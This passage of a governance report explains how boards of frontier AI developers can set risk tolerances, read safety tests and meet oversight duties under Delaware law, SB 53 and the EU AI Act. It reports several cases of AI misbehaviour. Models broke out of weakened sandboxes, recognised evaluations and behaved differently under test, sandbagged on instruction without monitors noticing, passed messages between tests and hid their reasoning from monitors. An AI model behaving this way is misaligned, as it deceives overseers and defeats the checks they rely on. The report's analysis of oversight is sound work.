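| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Thresholds for weapons, misaligned AI and automated research | No fixed level; the company judges whether benefits justify it |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* | Critical capability levels | "Manageable levels" |

### What changed in 2026

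Anthropic used to promise more than it does now. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept risks "below acceptable levels". It also promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Nobody outside the company knew what "acceptable" meant, but the promise did not depend on what other companies did.

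Anthropic's rewrite of 24 February 2026 ended that. The company now separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits only to the former. It cites the danger from less careful rivals and adds that a developer that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research. It still promises to delay if it is about to build a model that automates AI research and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, though it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell.

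OpenAI has had a narrower exception since 2025. If it confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must publicly acknowledge doing so, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

When developers base their risk standards on what rivals accept, those standards can weaken without anyone deciding to lower them. Suppose ten developers each accept 0.01 expected disasters a year because the others do. Each can call its own contribution small, but together they would cause an average of one disaster every ten years. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this by requiring the company to acknowledge significant absolute risks even where its own share is small. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve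 any Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with other developers.

Thresholds can also change as a release approaches. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic (2026) describes this as a minor revision in its log of policy changes. Campos pointed out that the change came about ten days before the release of Claude Opus 4, and suspected that the standard had been harder to meet than Anthropic expected. He still preferred that Anthropic change the standard openly rather than break its commitment.

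If a model has Critical cyber ability, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI expected to specify them before any model reached that level, but GPT-6 Astra may have reached it before the company had done so. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training. Some training of Astra continued under new security requirements.

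Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI improvised these protections when it should have had them ready. OpenAI could answer that it set stricter requirements before the work resumed. That meets the rule only if requirements written in the same few weeks count as "specified". OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A director could usefully ask whether the new version will have rules for a level that no model has reached yet.

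### Risk registers and grids

Most boards see risks in a register, which lists each risk with its owner, likelihood, severity, and what the company is doing about it. A register makes somebody responsible for each risk, but people can only list risks they have thought of. Stelling and colleagues scored most developers close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. In May 2026, OpenAI staff noticed agents from separate tests leaving each other messages, which few registers would have listed as a risk before then.

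Companies often turn the register into a coloured grid, with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a typical grid can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give the same rating to very different risks, and a higher rating to the smaller of two risks.

In a hypothetical grid, a risk's rating is its likelihood score multiplied by its severity score. The likelihood score is 1 for a yearly probability below 0.1%, 2 for up to 1%, 3 for up to 10% and 4 for anything higher. The severity score is 1 for fewer than 10 deaths, 2 for up to 1,000, 3 for up to 100,000 and 4 for anything higher.

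| Hazard | Rating | Expected deaths a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1% chance of 1,100 deaths | 3 × 3 = 9 | 12 |
| 9% chance of 90,000 deaths | 3 × 3 = 9 | 8,100 |
| 0.9% chance of 90,000 deaths | 2 × 3 = 6 | 810 |
| 0.09% chance of 8 billion deaths | 1 × 4 = 4 | 7.2 million |

The first two hazards get the same rating although one is about 670 times worse. Human extinction ranks last because the top severity band has no upper limit and all hazards in it count as equally severe. Cox found that grids can be "worse than useless" when the most severe hazards are also the least likely, which is roughly true of AI's dangers. A grid may still be a reasonable way to start discussing office security, but for catastrophic risks a board would do better with the estimates themselves, shown as ranges.

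### Capability tests, safeguard tests and safety cases

A capability test measures what a model could do for somebody determined to misuse it. OpenAI therefore tests versions that almost never refuse, with the best supporting software available. It starts with automated tests and decides in advance what score on each will count as a sign of danger. It can follow up with slower work, such as laboratory studies. OpenAI still treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it.

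A model that fails every one of these tests is probably safe in the area tested, but one that passes them all may or may not be dangerous in practice. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Detecting danger early has also been difficult. Anthropic's first policy relied on a safety buffer so that tests would catch a dangerous model before training had gone too far, but in 2024 the company admitted that its techniques could not predict the size of that buffer with confidence.

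Safeguard tests measure how often a model's protections fail. Specialists try to get past its refusals and filters, and companies pay outsiders who succeed. Because the result is a failure rate, these tests are the easiest to connect to a risk tolerance.

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues list the usual arguments: the model cannot do the harm, the safeguards would prevent it, or the model is unlikely to try. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company introduced safety cases in 2026 and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to the public.

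People may write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe anyway and had missed the fault. A board can reduce this danger by asking someone outside the team to write the strongest case against release.

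### From a tolerance to a number of tests

The invented developer now has a model well past its capability threshold. As before, 20 capable groups a year try to misuse it. Its safeguards let 5% of attempts through, and 1% of those succeed because of the model:

20 × 5% × 1% = 0.01 expected disasters a year

That is one a century, or 0.01 a year, which is ten times the board's tolerance of 0.001 a year. If the number of attempts and the model's usefulness stay the same, the company must cut the pass rate from 5% to 0.5% to meet the tolerance.

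The company then has to show that it has done so. If the true pass rate were 0.5%, each test attempt would have a 99.5% chance of failing, and *n* independent attempts would all fail with probability 0.995ⁿ. That probability falls below 5% at 598 attempts. So after about 600 attempts without a success, the company can say with 95% confidence that the pass rate is below 0.5%. If one attempt succeeds, the company needs about 950 attempts in total.

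Small tests prove little. After 50 attempts without a success, the pass rate could still be nearly 6%, so the company could not show an improvement on the original 5%. Good safeguards can also fail the larger test. If the true pass rate were 0.1%, a fifth of the acceptable rate, there would still be a 45% chance that at least one of 600 attempts got through. Managers would then be tempted to run the test again. If the safeguards really let 0.5% through, repeating the test would give about a 40% chance of at least one clean result in ten tests. Directors should therefore ask how many rounds of testing there were, as well as the result of the last one.

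The other figures matter just as much, and they are guesses.

| Assumption | Pass rate allowed | Test attempts needed without a success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 0.5% | About 600 |
| 200 attempts a year instead of 20 | 0.05% | About 6,000 |
| 0.1% succeed because of the model instead of 1% | 5% | About 60 |

Under the last assumption, the original safeguards were already good enough. A manager who wants to release the model could justify doing so without changing any test results, by arguing that attackers are slightly less competent than the experts thought. The board should settle these assumptions before it sees any results.

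### When test attempts differ from real ones

The calculation treats an attempt as a single event, but a real attacker who fails will try again. If each of the 20 groups made 100 independent tries, each with a 0.5% chance of success, 39% of the groups would get through. The expected number of disasters would be about 0.08 a year, 80 times the tolerance. For a comparable test, each attempt has to be a campaign by a skilled team over days or weeks, and running 600 of those would be very expensive.

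Test attempts are also rarely independent. If 600 prompts are variations on ten methods, the test is closer to ten attempts, and ten failed attempts are compatible with a pass rate of 26%. Real attackers also copy each other, so the pass rate can jump for everyone once somebody publishes a method that works. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its standard for weapons safeguards but doesn't guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

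Filters would not protect against someone who stole the model's weights. If thieves passed the weights to all 20 groups, the expected number of disasters would be 0.2 a year. Even with perfect filters, the board could stay within its tolerance only if the chance of such a theft was below 0.5% a year.

### Models that suspect a test

A filter that works separately from the model blocks the same requests whether or not the model detects the test. Tests of a model's own behaviour are less reliable, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

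Suppose, pessimistically, that a model always behaves well when it suspects a test. Only 24 of 600 tests would then show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. If it did nothing wrong in those 24, its failure rate when it doesn't suspect a test could still be nearly 12%. A board that saw "600 tests, no failures" would think it had evidence that the rate was no higher than 0.5%.

The pessimistic assumption may well be false. A model can mention that it may be in a test and then do what it would have done anyway. It may also suspect that it is being tested when it is doing real work, and would then behave well there too. But the test results look the same in all these cases.

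Capability tests have a similar weakness. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, when instructed to underperform in evaluations, could do so without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI did not find it doing this without instructions. Still, a low score on a dangerous task is weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability than it was when models could not hide their abilities. For models that do hold back, OpenAI's framework calls for either tests that overcome this or a deliberately high estimate of their abilities.

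Researchers have some ways around this problem. They can build tests from real work, as OpenAI did with more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. In that simulation, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Researchers can also suppress the activity inside a model that is associated with recognising a test. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

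Monitoring real use also helps, and it can provide warning indicators that trigger a fixed response. In OpenAI's system, a likely breach of a critical security boundary alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. But monitors depend partly on reading a model's reasoning. The UK institute found that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing their reasoning down, and that they have become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows.

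### Anthropic's "low" rating for Claude Mythos 5.2

In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. In a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed test environment), the model used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

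The fall from 39% is large, and a director can reasonably conclude that something improved. The difference from Opus 5.5 doesn't support the same conclusion, because Anthropic would have needed about 60,000 scenarios for each model to distinguish a gap of 0.2 percentage points from chance.

The 3.1% was measured in a sandbox that Anthropic had weakened on purpose to see what the model would do with an opportunity, so it is not the chance of a disaster, or even of a break-in during normal use. To turn the result into a real-world rate, a director would need to know how often such opportunities come up. If the model did a million tasks a day and one in 10,000 offered a similar opening, 3.1% would mean about three incidents a day. Most of those might be trivial, like reading a file nobody had meant to protect, or monitors might catch them. If the openings were a thousand times rarer, there would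 be about one incident a year.

"Low" is harder still to interpret because Anthropic states no numerical tolerance. A director cannot tell whether it means one chance in a hundred or one in a million, or what result would have made the risk "moderate". Directors may see more than the public does, because Anthropic (2026) says it sends its Risk Reports to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust every three to six months. They could ask what range of probabilities "low" covers and what finding would change the rating.

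Directors should also ask how much of the improvement depends on the model noticing that it is being tested. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The company could compare the misbehaviour rate in scenarios where the model voiced suspicion with the rate in those where it did not. If both rates were about 3%, the result would be more reassuring, although a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. If nearly all the misbehaviour occurred in scenarios where the model voiced no suspicion, directors would have good reason to doubt the rating.

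## Directors' legal duty to oversee risk

Directors who have good reason to doubt a safety rating and do nothing could, in principle, have to defend their inaction in court. Delaware's duty of oversight requires directors to set up a reporting system for the company's central risks and to act on its warnings. OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta are incorporated in Delaware. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington state and SpaceX in Texas, so Delaware's duty does not apply directly to their directors.

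Directors owe this duty to the company and its shareholders, so people injured by a company's products can't sue under it. Shareholders enforce it through a derivative suit, a lawsuit on the company's behalf in which any money recovered goes to the company. They must first ask the board to sue, or explain in detail why at least half the directors could not consider the request fairly. They usually argue that the directors would probably be liable themselves. Many oversight suits fail at this stage.

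### From Caremark to McDonald's

Lawyers call directors' duty to oversee risk the Caremark duty, after a health-care company that paid about $250 million to settle accusations of paying doctors to refer patients. In 1996 Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement with shareholders in which the directors paid nothing. But he wrote that a board must try in good faith to make sure information about legal compliance reaches it. He also called the claim that directors failed in this duty "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on (*Duty of Oversight*, 2026).

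*Stone v. Ritter* (2006) concerned AmSouth, a bank that paid $50 million in penalties after failing to report suspicious transactions. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled for the directors, but held that directors are liable if they utterly fail to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously fail to monitor it. The court treated either failure as disloyalty rather than carelessness. Delaware lets companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty.

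*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed how a board could fail the first part. Blue Bell, a Texas ice-cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the complaint, the board had no food-safety committee, did not regularly discuss food safety and did not require managers to report problems. Blue Bell replied that it followed government food-safety rules. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because managers' compliance with those rules did not mean that the board was overseeing food safety, which was "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream.

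In 2021 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's main business court, applied both parts to Boeing after the two 737 MAX crashes. Shareholders alleged that the board had no system for overseeing aircraft safety and had treated the first crash mainly as a public-relations problem. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million. The company also created a board safety committee and agreed that at least three directors would have relevant expertise.

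*McDonald's* (2023) extended the duty to officers, the executives who run a company, within their own areas of responsibility. Shareholders alleged that the head of human resources had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. The same reasoning could apply to an AI developer's head of safety who kept a serious warning from the board. The court later dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors, who had responded once they learned of the problem.

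### What a plaintiff must show

A plaintiff must show bad faith, which means that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Even gross negligence is not enough. The fullest recent explanation is *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026). In January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off a Boeing 737 at 15,000 feet because workers had not replaced four bolts. Shareholders sued again, and Zurn, the judge who had allowed the earlier Boeing case to proceed, dismissed the new one.

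Boeing's new safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and the full board discussed safety at every meeting. The shareholders filled 95 pages with warnings from board papers. Zurn found that none was a "red flag", a warning so clear that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty. Some concerned ordinary business problems, such as an inexperienced workforce. Others were unrelated to the missing bolts, or mentioned regulators' notices but not their subject.

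Workers were certifying unfinished jobs as complete, and managers told the board in 2023 that their efforts had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". Zurn treated this as an ongoing problem that managers were trying to fix. An AI developer's board might therefore avoid liability even if it heard every quarter that models were escaping from test environments, as long as each report described a new plan. A warning that models misreport their work would probably not count as a warning about biological weapons.

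Zurn had a good reason for this approach, because managers would send the board fewer candid reports if every one could later serve as evidence of disloyalty. But the company already had the committee created by the first settlement when the panel blew off one of its planes, so a board can fulfil the duty while the company's products remain dangerous.

### Business risk and breaches of law

Courts have been much more willing to apply the duty to breaches of law than to business risk. In *Citigroup* (2009), shareholders argued that directors had ignored signs of a housing market collapse that cost the bank billions of dollars. The Court of Chancery dismissed the oversight claim and called monitoring business risk "fundamentally different" from monitoring legal compliance. Companies have to take business risks to make money, and a judge looking back can't easily tell whether a loss came from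 poor judgment or bad luck.

This is a serious obstacle to using the duty against catastrophic AI risk. Blue Bell and Boeing both operated under detailed safety regulation. If an AI developer released a model with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe but broke no law, a court could treat the release as a business decision. *Splitting Caremark's Atom* (Bubb and Cohen, 2026) observes that because courts focus on illegality, the duty does not cover failures to monitor ordinary business risks, even when those failures are catastrophic. It proposes separate duties for protecting investors and for enforcing public law.

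The exclusion is not absolute. In 2022, a judge dismissed an oversight claim against SolarWinds' directors, brought after hackers used the company's software to reach its customers, including US government agencies. But he said he could imagine an "extreme hypothetical" in which directors were liable for failing to monitor business risk. The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* suggests that AI could be such a case because some of its risks are extreme. However, the judge was imagining extreme bad faith by directors, and directors can act in good faith even when the risk they oversee is extreme.

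CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Should Caremark Encompass?* argues for extending directors' duty of oversight to business risk and ethics, and notes that courts have neither ruled out this extension nor adopted it. For now, a shareholder worried about catastrophic risk would have a stronger claim if the company had broken a law.

### What SB 53 and the EU AI Act require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, supplies such a law. Its main requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. They must:

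- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it every year
- explain in the framework how they set capability thresholds, choose safeguards, use outside evaluators, protect model weights and make sure that staff follow the framework
- publish a report, including a summary of risk assessments, before releasing a new frontier model
- send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models inside the company
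- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

A critical safety incident can occur without an injury, such as when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Whether the Hugging Face break-in would have qualified depends on what the models did to OpenAI's controls and how a court would interpret "designed to provoke".

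Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can sue for penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. That would hardly deter the developer in the earlier example, which stood to gain $8 billion by releasing a model 60 days early. Delaware law gives SB 53 more force. In *Massey Energy* (2011), a case about a mining company accused of flouting safety law, the Court of Chancery said that directors cannot loyally seek profit by knowingly breaking the law. A board that knowingly violated SB 53 because the profit exceeded the penalty would therefore breach its duty, although shareholders could recover only what the violation cost the company.

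The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, which even a board thinking only of shareholders would want to avoid.

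These laws bring only part of safety risk within the duty of oversight. A highly capable model trained with less computing power can fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model. SB 53 also lets each developer decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, so a board could ensure that the company follows every procedure in its framework and still approve a level of risk that most people would reject.

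### Compliance frameworks and voluntary policies

SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its published framework, which gives the company a reason to promise less in it. OpenAI and Anthropic each now have a compliance document and a separate voluntary policy. Anthropic published its *Frontier Compliance Framework* in December 2025, the month before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic says its *Responsible Scaling Policy* remains voluntary and reflects what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from what the law requires.

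OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements". OpenAI (2026) describes the older *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework a "watered-down version". The first four rows below list its main complaints, and the last two cover points on which the newer framework is broader or firmer.

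| Subject | *Preparedness Framework* (voluntary) | *Frontier Governance Framework* (compliance) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model with Critical abilities | Halt development until adequate safeguards are specified | No equivalent halt |
| Outside experts | Commits to outside evaluation and testing of safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Internal safety group | Assesses thresholds and whether safeguards suffice | Makes recommendations |
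| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Covered in some cases |
| Manipulation and loss of control | Not among the three tracked areas | Included, though OpenAI calls much of this work exploratory |
| Changes | Yearly review intended; unchanged for 17 months by September 2026 | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days |

The critics are right about the most important point, the requirement to halt development. If a company's two documents conflict under commercial pressure, managers have more reason to follow the one the attorney general can enforce. The company may still have a reasonable motive for keeping both, because it can experiment more freely in a policy that carries no penalties. If every promise became enforceable, it might remove the ambitious ones.

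### Which document would bind directors

No court has decided this, but a shareholder would find the compliance framework easier to use. The closest precedent is *Clovis Oncology* (2019). The directors of a drug company with one especially promising cancer drug allegedly ignored signs that managers were inflating trial results by counting responses that the trial's protocol excluded. The company had agreed to the protocol and regulations required it to follow it, so breaking its own rules became a legal problem. SB 53 similarly requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes.

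A voluntary policy could still matter as evidence of what directors knew. Suppose managers tell OpenAI's board that a model has exceeded a limit in the *Preparedness Framework*, and the board lets development continue without safeguards. The directors could hardly claim that nobody had warned them. Zurn quoted an earlier ruling that a red flag can be a sign that a company is breaking the law "or otherwise headed for a corporate trauma", which would help shareholders who sued the directors. The directors could answer that a company may change a voluntary policy at any time, and that departing from one is a business decision.

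SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company could therefore break the law by telling the public that it follows its voluntary policy while ignoring it, even if it kept every promise in its compliance framework.

Vague wording in either document protects directors. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Massey Claims Arising From Close Of Merger* (2026) describes a suit against directors of Illumina, a biotechnology company, who completed an acquisition despite an EU order not to. Their lawyers had advised them at length, and the EU's highest court later ruled that the European Commission had no jurisdiction. The Delaware judge dismissed the suit in October 2026, calling the directors' choice "an exercise in business judgment in the face of uncertain regulatory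 risk". If a framework commits a company only to keeping risk at "acceptable levels", a board with similar advice could nearly always say it believed it was complying.

These rulings suggest how claims against an AI developer's board might fare:

| What the board did | Likely result |
| --- | --- |
| Set up no reporting on dangerous abilities, which the law requires the company to assess | Strong claim, as at Blue Bell |
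| Knew that the company was breaking its compliance framework, and did nothing | Strong claim |
| Heard of repeated failures, each with a plan to fix them | Probably fails, as at Boeing in 2026 |
| Ignored a breach of the voluntary policy | Uncertain |
| Accepted a 1% chance of catastrophe without breaking any law | Probably fails, as at Citigroup |

### AI that builds better AI

Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* argues that the duty already applies to companies using recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system changes the way it improves itself. The argument covers systems whose changes last, make later versions better at changing themselves, and happen with little human review. If a company depends on such a system, the system's safety is central to the business, so under *Marchand* the board needs a way to stay informed about it. The article also argues that companies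 leave out human approval and permanent logs to save money, which makes the failure of oversight deliberate and bad faith easier to prove.

The argument about reporting is convincing when a board receives no information. The article suggests that a logistics company whose software rewrites its own scheduling code overnight might be a clearer test case than an AI laboratory. SB 53 strengthens the argument as applied to AI laboratories, because it requires them to assess the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Anthropic's directors would also struggle to claim ignorance, because they signed a prospectus that warned of such risks.

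The argument for bad faith is weaker when a company deliberately omits a control to save money, because its directors may honestly believe that the remaining controls are enough. Courts usually protect such choices, as Zurn did with Boeing's production targets. The article acknowledges that a governance failure alone does not prove bad faith, and that no court has yet treated this technology as mission critical. Its argument is strongest when advisers tell directors that a design will make the system impossible to monitor, and the directors approve it anyway without requiring adequate controls.

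In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, law professor Pierluigi Matera treats evidence that the monitoring system itself is failing as another kind of warning. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on the evaluations behind the Hugging Face attack. A director who knew this before the attack and did not ask for a fix would face a greater risk of liability than one who had received only general reports about cyber risk. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the Safety and Security Committee knew of OpenAI's earlier failures to contain its models.

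### The trial of Meta's directors

Oversight claims almost never reach trial. The first one tried against a public company's directors involved Facebook, now Meta, which paid a $5 billion fine in 2019 for breaking a privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission. Shareholders sued Mark Zuckerberg and other directors for at least $7 billion. The trial began in July 2025, and the case settled after one day of testimony, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026).

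The directors' side agreed to settle for $190 million, less than 3% of the amount claimed, and the court approved the deal in April 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Meta Board Resolves Investors’ Privacy Claims for $190 Million* (2025), the money goes to Meta rather than to individual investors. Bloomberg Law reports that insurers will pay it. Because the judge never ruled on the claims, DLA Piper (2025) concludes that the limits of oversight liability remain unsettled. The investors also had an advantage because Meta had broken a specific agreement with a regulator, and many AI cases would lack such an agreement.

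Some lawyers think the duty has grown too large. Shapira (2024) writes in *Special Litigation Committees in Caremark Cases* that an oversight suit now follows virtually every corporate fiasco. Stephen Bainbridge, a law professor quoted in Harvard Undergraduate Law Review's *Red Flags and Caremark*, wondered whether the expansion since *Marchand* might "swallow the whole of corporate law". If directors could be personally liable whenever a serious risk came true, they might avoid worthwhile risks or refuse to join the boards that most need good directors.

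In *Oversizing Caremark*, Shiman makes nearly the opposite complaint. He finds, from an empirical study of oversight cases, that the duty has changed what boards do but that courts rarely hold directors liable under it. The two views are compatible, since a suit can be expensive to defend even if it fails. The second Boeing decision supports Shiman's view. In *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, Yim, Cohen and Weiden read it as narrowing the duty. For an AI developer, the duty's main practical effect may be that directors hold regular safety meetings and keep minutes, which is useful if they also ask hard questions.

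### Who can enforce a public benefit purpose

Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how a public benefit corporation's directors balance the interests they must consider, and those who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares. At a listed company, they must own either 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Directors do not owe members of the public a duty merely because they have an interest in the company's purpose.

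Anthropic's shareholders need only $2 million of shares to sue, rather than 2% of the company, which would cost $30 billion at its valuation of $1.5 trillion. Anthropic priced its shares at $83, according to a Financial Times headline listed by CLS Blue Sky Blog, so about 24,100 shares would have been enough. A charity worried about AI safety could buy that many and sue if the board neglected the public, and a hedge fund could do the same if the board neglected profit. OpenAI's shares are not listed, so its investors need the full 2%. That would be worth $4 billion or more, since the OpenAI Foundation's stake alone is worth close to $200 billion.

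Even a shareholder with enough shares to sue would probably lose. Directors satisfy the balancing requirement if their decision is informed, they have no conflict of interest, and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve it. Owning shares is not by itself a conflict. Unless the company's charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who fails to meet the requirement has not acted disloyally, so the company can excuse them from paying damages.

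The attorneys general of California and Delaware also supervise OpenAI. They obtained its promise to consider only its mission when making decisions about safety and security, and they can act to protect the charitable assets of the foundation that controls the company. They don't need to own shares to do this, and they represent the public rather than investors. But Not For Private Gain notes that the contract defining the Safety and Security Committee's powers is not public, so outsiders can't easily report breaches to the attorneys general.

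### What exchanges and the SEC require

Stock-exchange rules focus more on audit committees than on safety. A company listed on the New York Stock Exchange must have an audit committee of at least three independent directors, who must discuss its policies for assessing and managing risk. Another committee may do most of this work, but the audit committee must still review the process in general terms. The exchange also requires an internal audit function, normally within a year of listing. In November 2026, according to a headline on the same blog, the law firm Cleary Gottlieb reported that the exchange might give new companies five years to set one up.

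Nasdaq, where Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are listed, does not require companies to have internal auditors or require their audit committees to discuss risk policies in general. An AI developer listed there could therefore operate without internal auditors, the staff best placed to check whether its safety procedures work.

The SEC requires listed companies to disclose their material risks and describe the board's role in overseeing risk. Since 2023 it has also required them to describe how the board oversees cybersecurity threats, including which committee is responsible. These rules only require disclosure, so a company with weak oversight can comply by describing it accurately. In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies also disclose how they define AI, how their boards oversee its use, and how it materially affects their operations. The recommendation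 is not binding, and a developer could follow it without saying how many people its models might harm.

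## What board committees can decide at each developer

Delaware law allows a board to give a committee nearly all of the board's powers or almost none. Neither the stock exchanges nor the SEC requires an AI developer to have a safety committee or specifies what one may decide. One company's committee may therefore be able to stop the release of a model, while another's can only read about the release afterwards.

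### Four grades of authority

A committee's authority over a decision can have any of four grades:

- To be told: management must inform the committee, either before it acts or afterwards.
- To advise: the committee may recommend a course of action, but others may reject it.
- To delay: the committee can hold up a decision until management meets a condition, such as finishing a test.
- To forbid: the committee can refuse outright, and only a higher body can reverse the refusal.

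In the earlier example, a developer could earn $8 billion by releasing a model 60 days early, at ten times the risk of catastrophe its board tolerates. A committee that only had a right to be informed would learn of the danger but could take no formal action. A committee that could advise might recommend waiting, but the chief executive might still release the model early. A committee with the power to delay could require the 60-day wait. It would need the power to forbid release only if the safeguards were still inadequate after that and management still wanted to proceed. A power to delay without a time limit is close to a power to forbid, so it matters who decides that the condition for ending the delay has been met.

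Even a request for information can be expensive. In the example, each day of waiting costs the company about $133 million, so a three-day wait for more data costs $400 million.

The full board of any company can forbid a release, because the managers work for it. The committee's grade determines whether a few directors who specialise in safety can forbid one without persuading colleagues who may care more about revenue. A body may have power over people instead of decisions, for instance by choosing the directors. That power can change everything a company does, but it is poorly suited to stopping a single release.

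### How OpenAI's committee gained the power to halt releases

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024 with authority only to advise. It had 90 days to review the company's safeguards and make recommendations to the full board. Four directors, including chief executive Sam Altman, led the committee, and five senior technical staff also joined (OpenAI, 2024). Six of the nine members, Altman and the five staff who worked for him, were therefore advising the board on limits to their own work.

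As a result of the review, the SSC became an independent committee chaired by Zico Kolter, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (September 2024). Its other named members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general. Company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee would approve a new framework with criteria for launching models.

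OpenAI gave the SSC authority to delay a release "along with the full board", which left it unclear whether the committee's four directors could delay a launch that the rest of the board wanted. The *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lets the committee review management's decisions and demand reports but gives the board the power to reverse decisions, so the question remains open.

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 raised its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to the highest grade. Until then, the nonprofit's board had governed the whole organisation. The operating company now has its own board, but the SSC remains a committee of the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. Under the agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the SSC can require safeguards, including halting a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. Not For Private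 Gain describes this as an effective right of approval over the company's safety and security decisions.

The agreements mention halting releases but not halting training. The SSC might still be able to stop a training run, since it oversees model development as well as deployment and a pause is one way to reduce a danger. The nonprofit board set out the SSC's exact authority in a written consent that OpenAI has not published. In September 2026, the *Preparedness Framework* still described the old arrangement, so its account of whether the SSC could overrule a manager was out of date.

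OpenAI is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. The Foundation appoints the company's directors through a special class of stock, but the SSC's rights over the company come from a contract. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that both the Foundation's appointment power and the SSC's rights would remain in force after a listing.

### The delays on record

In May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, Kolter said the SSC had formally requested two delays, which is the best evidence that the committee has used its authority. He said the committee had also asked for information or more data before its final review on many other occasions, which also delayed a model.

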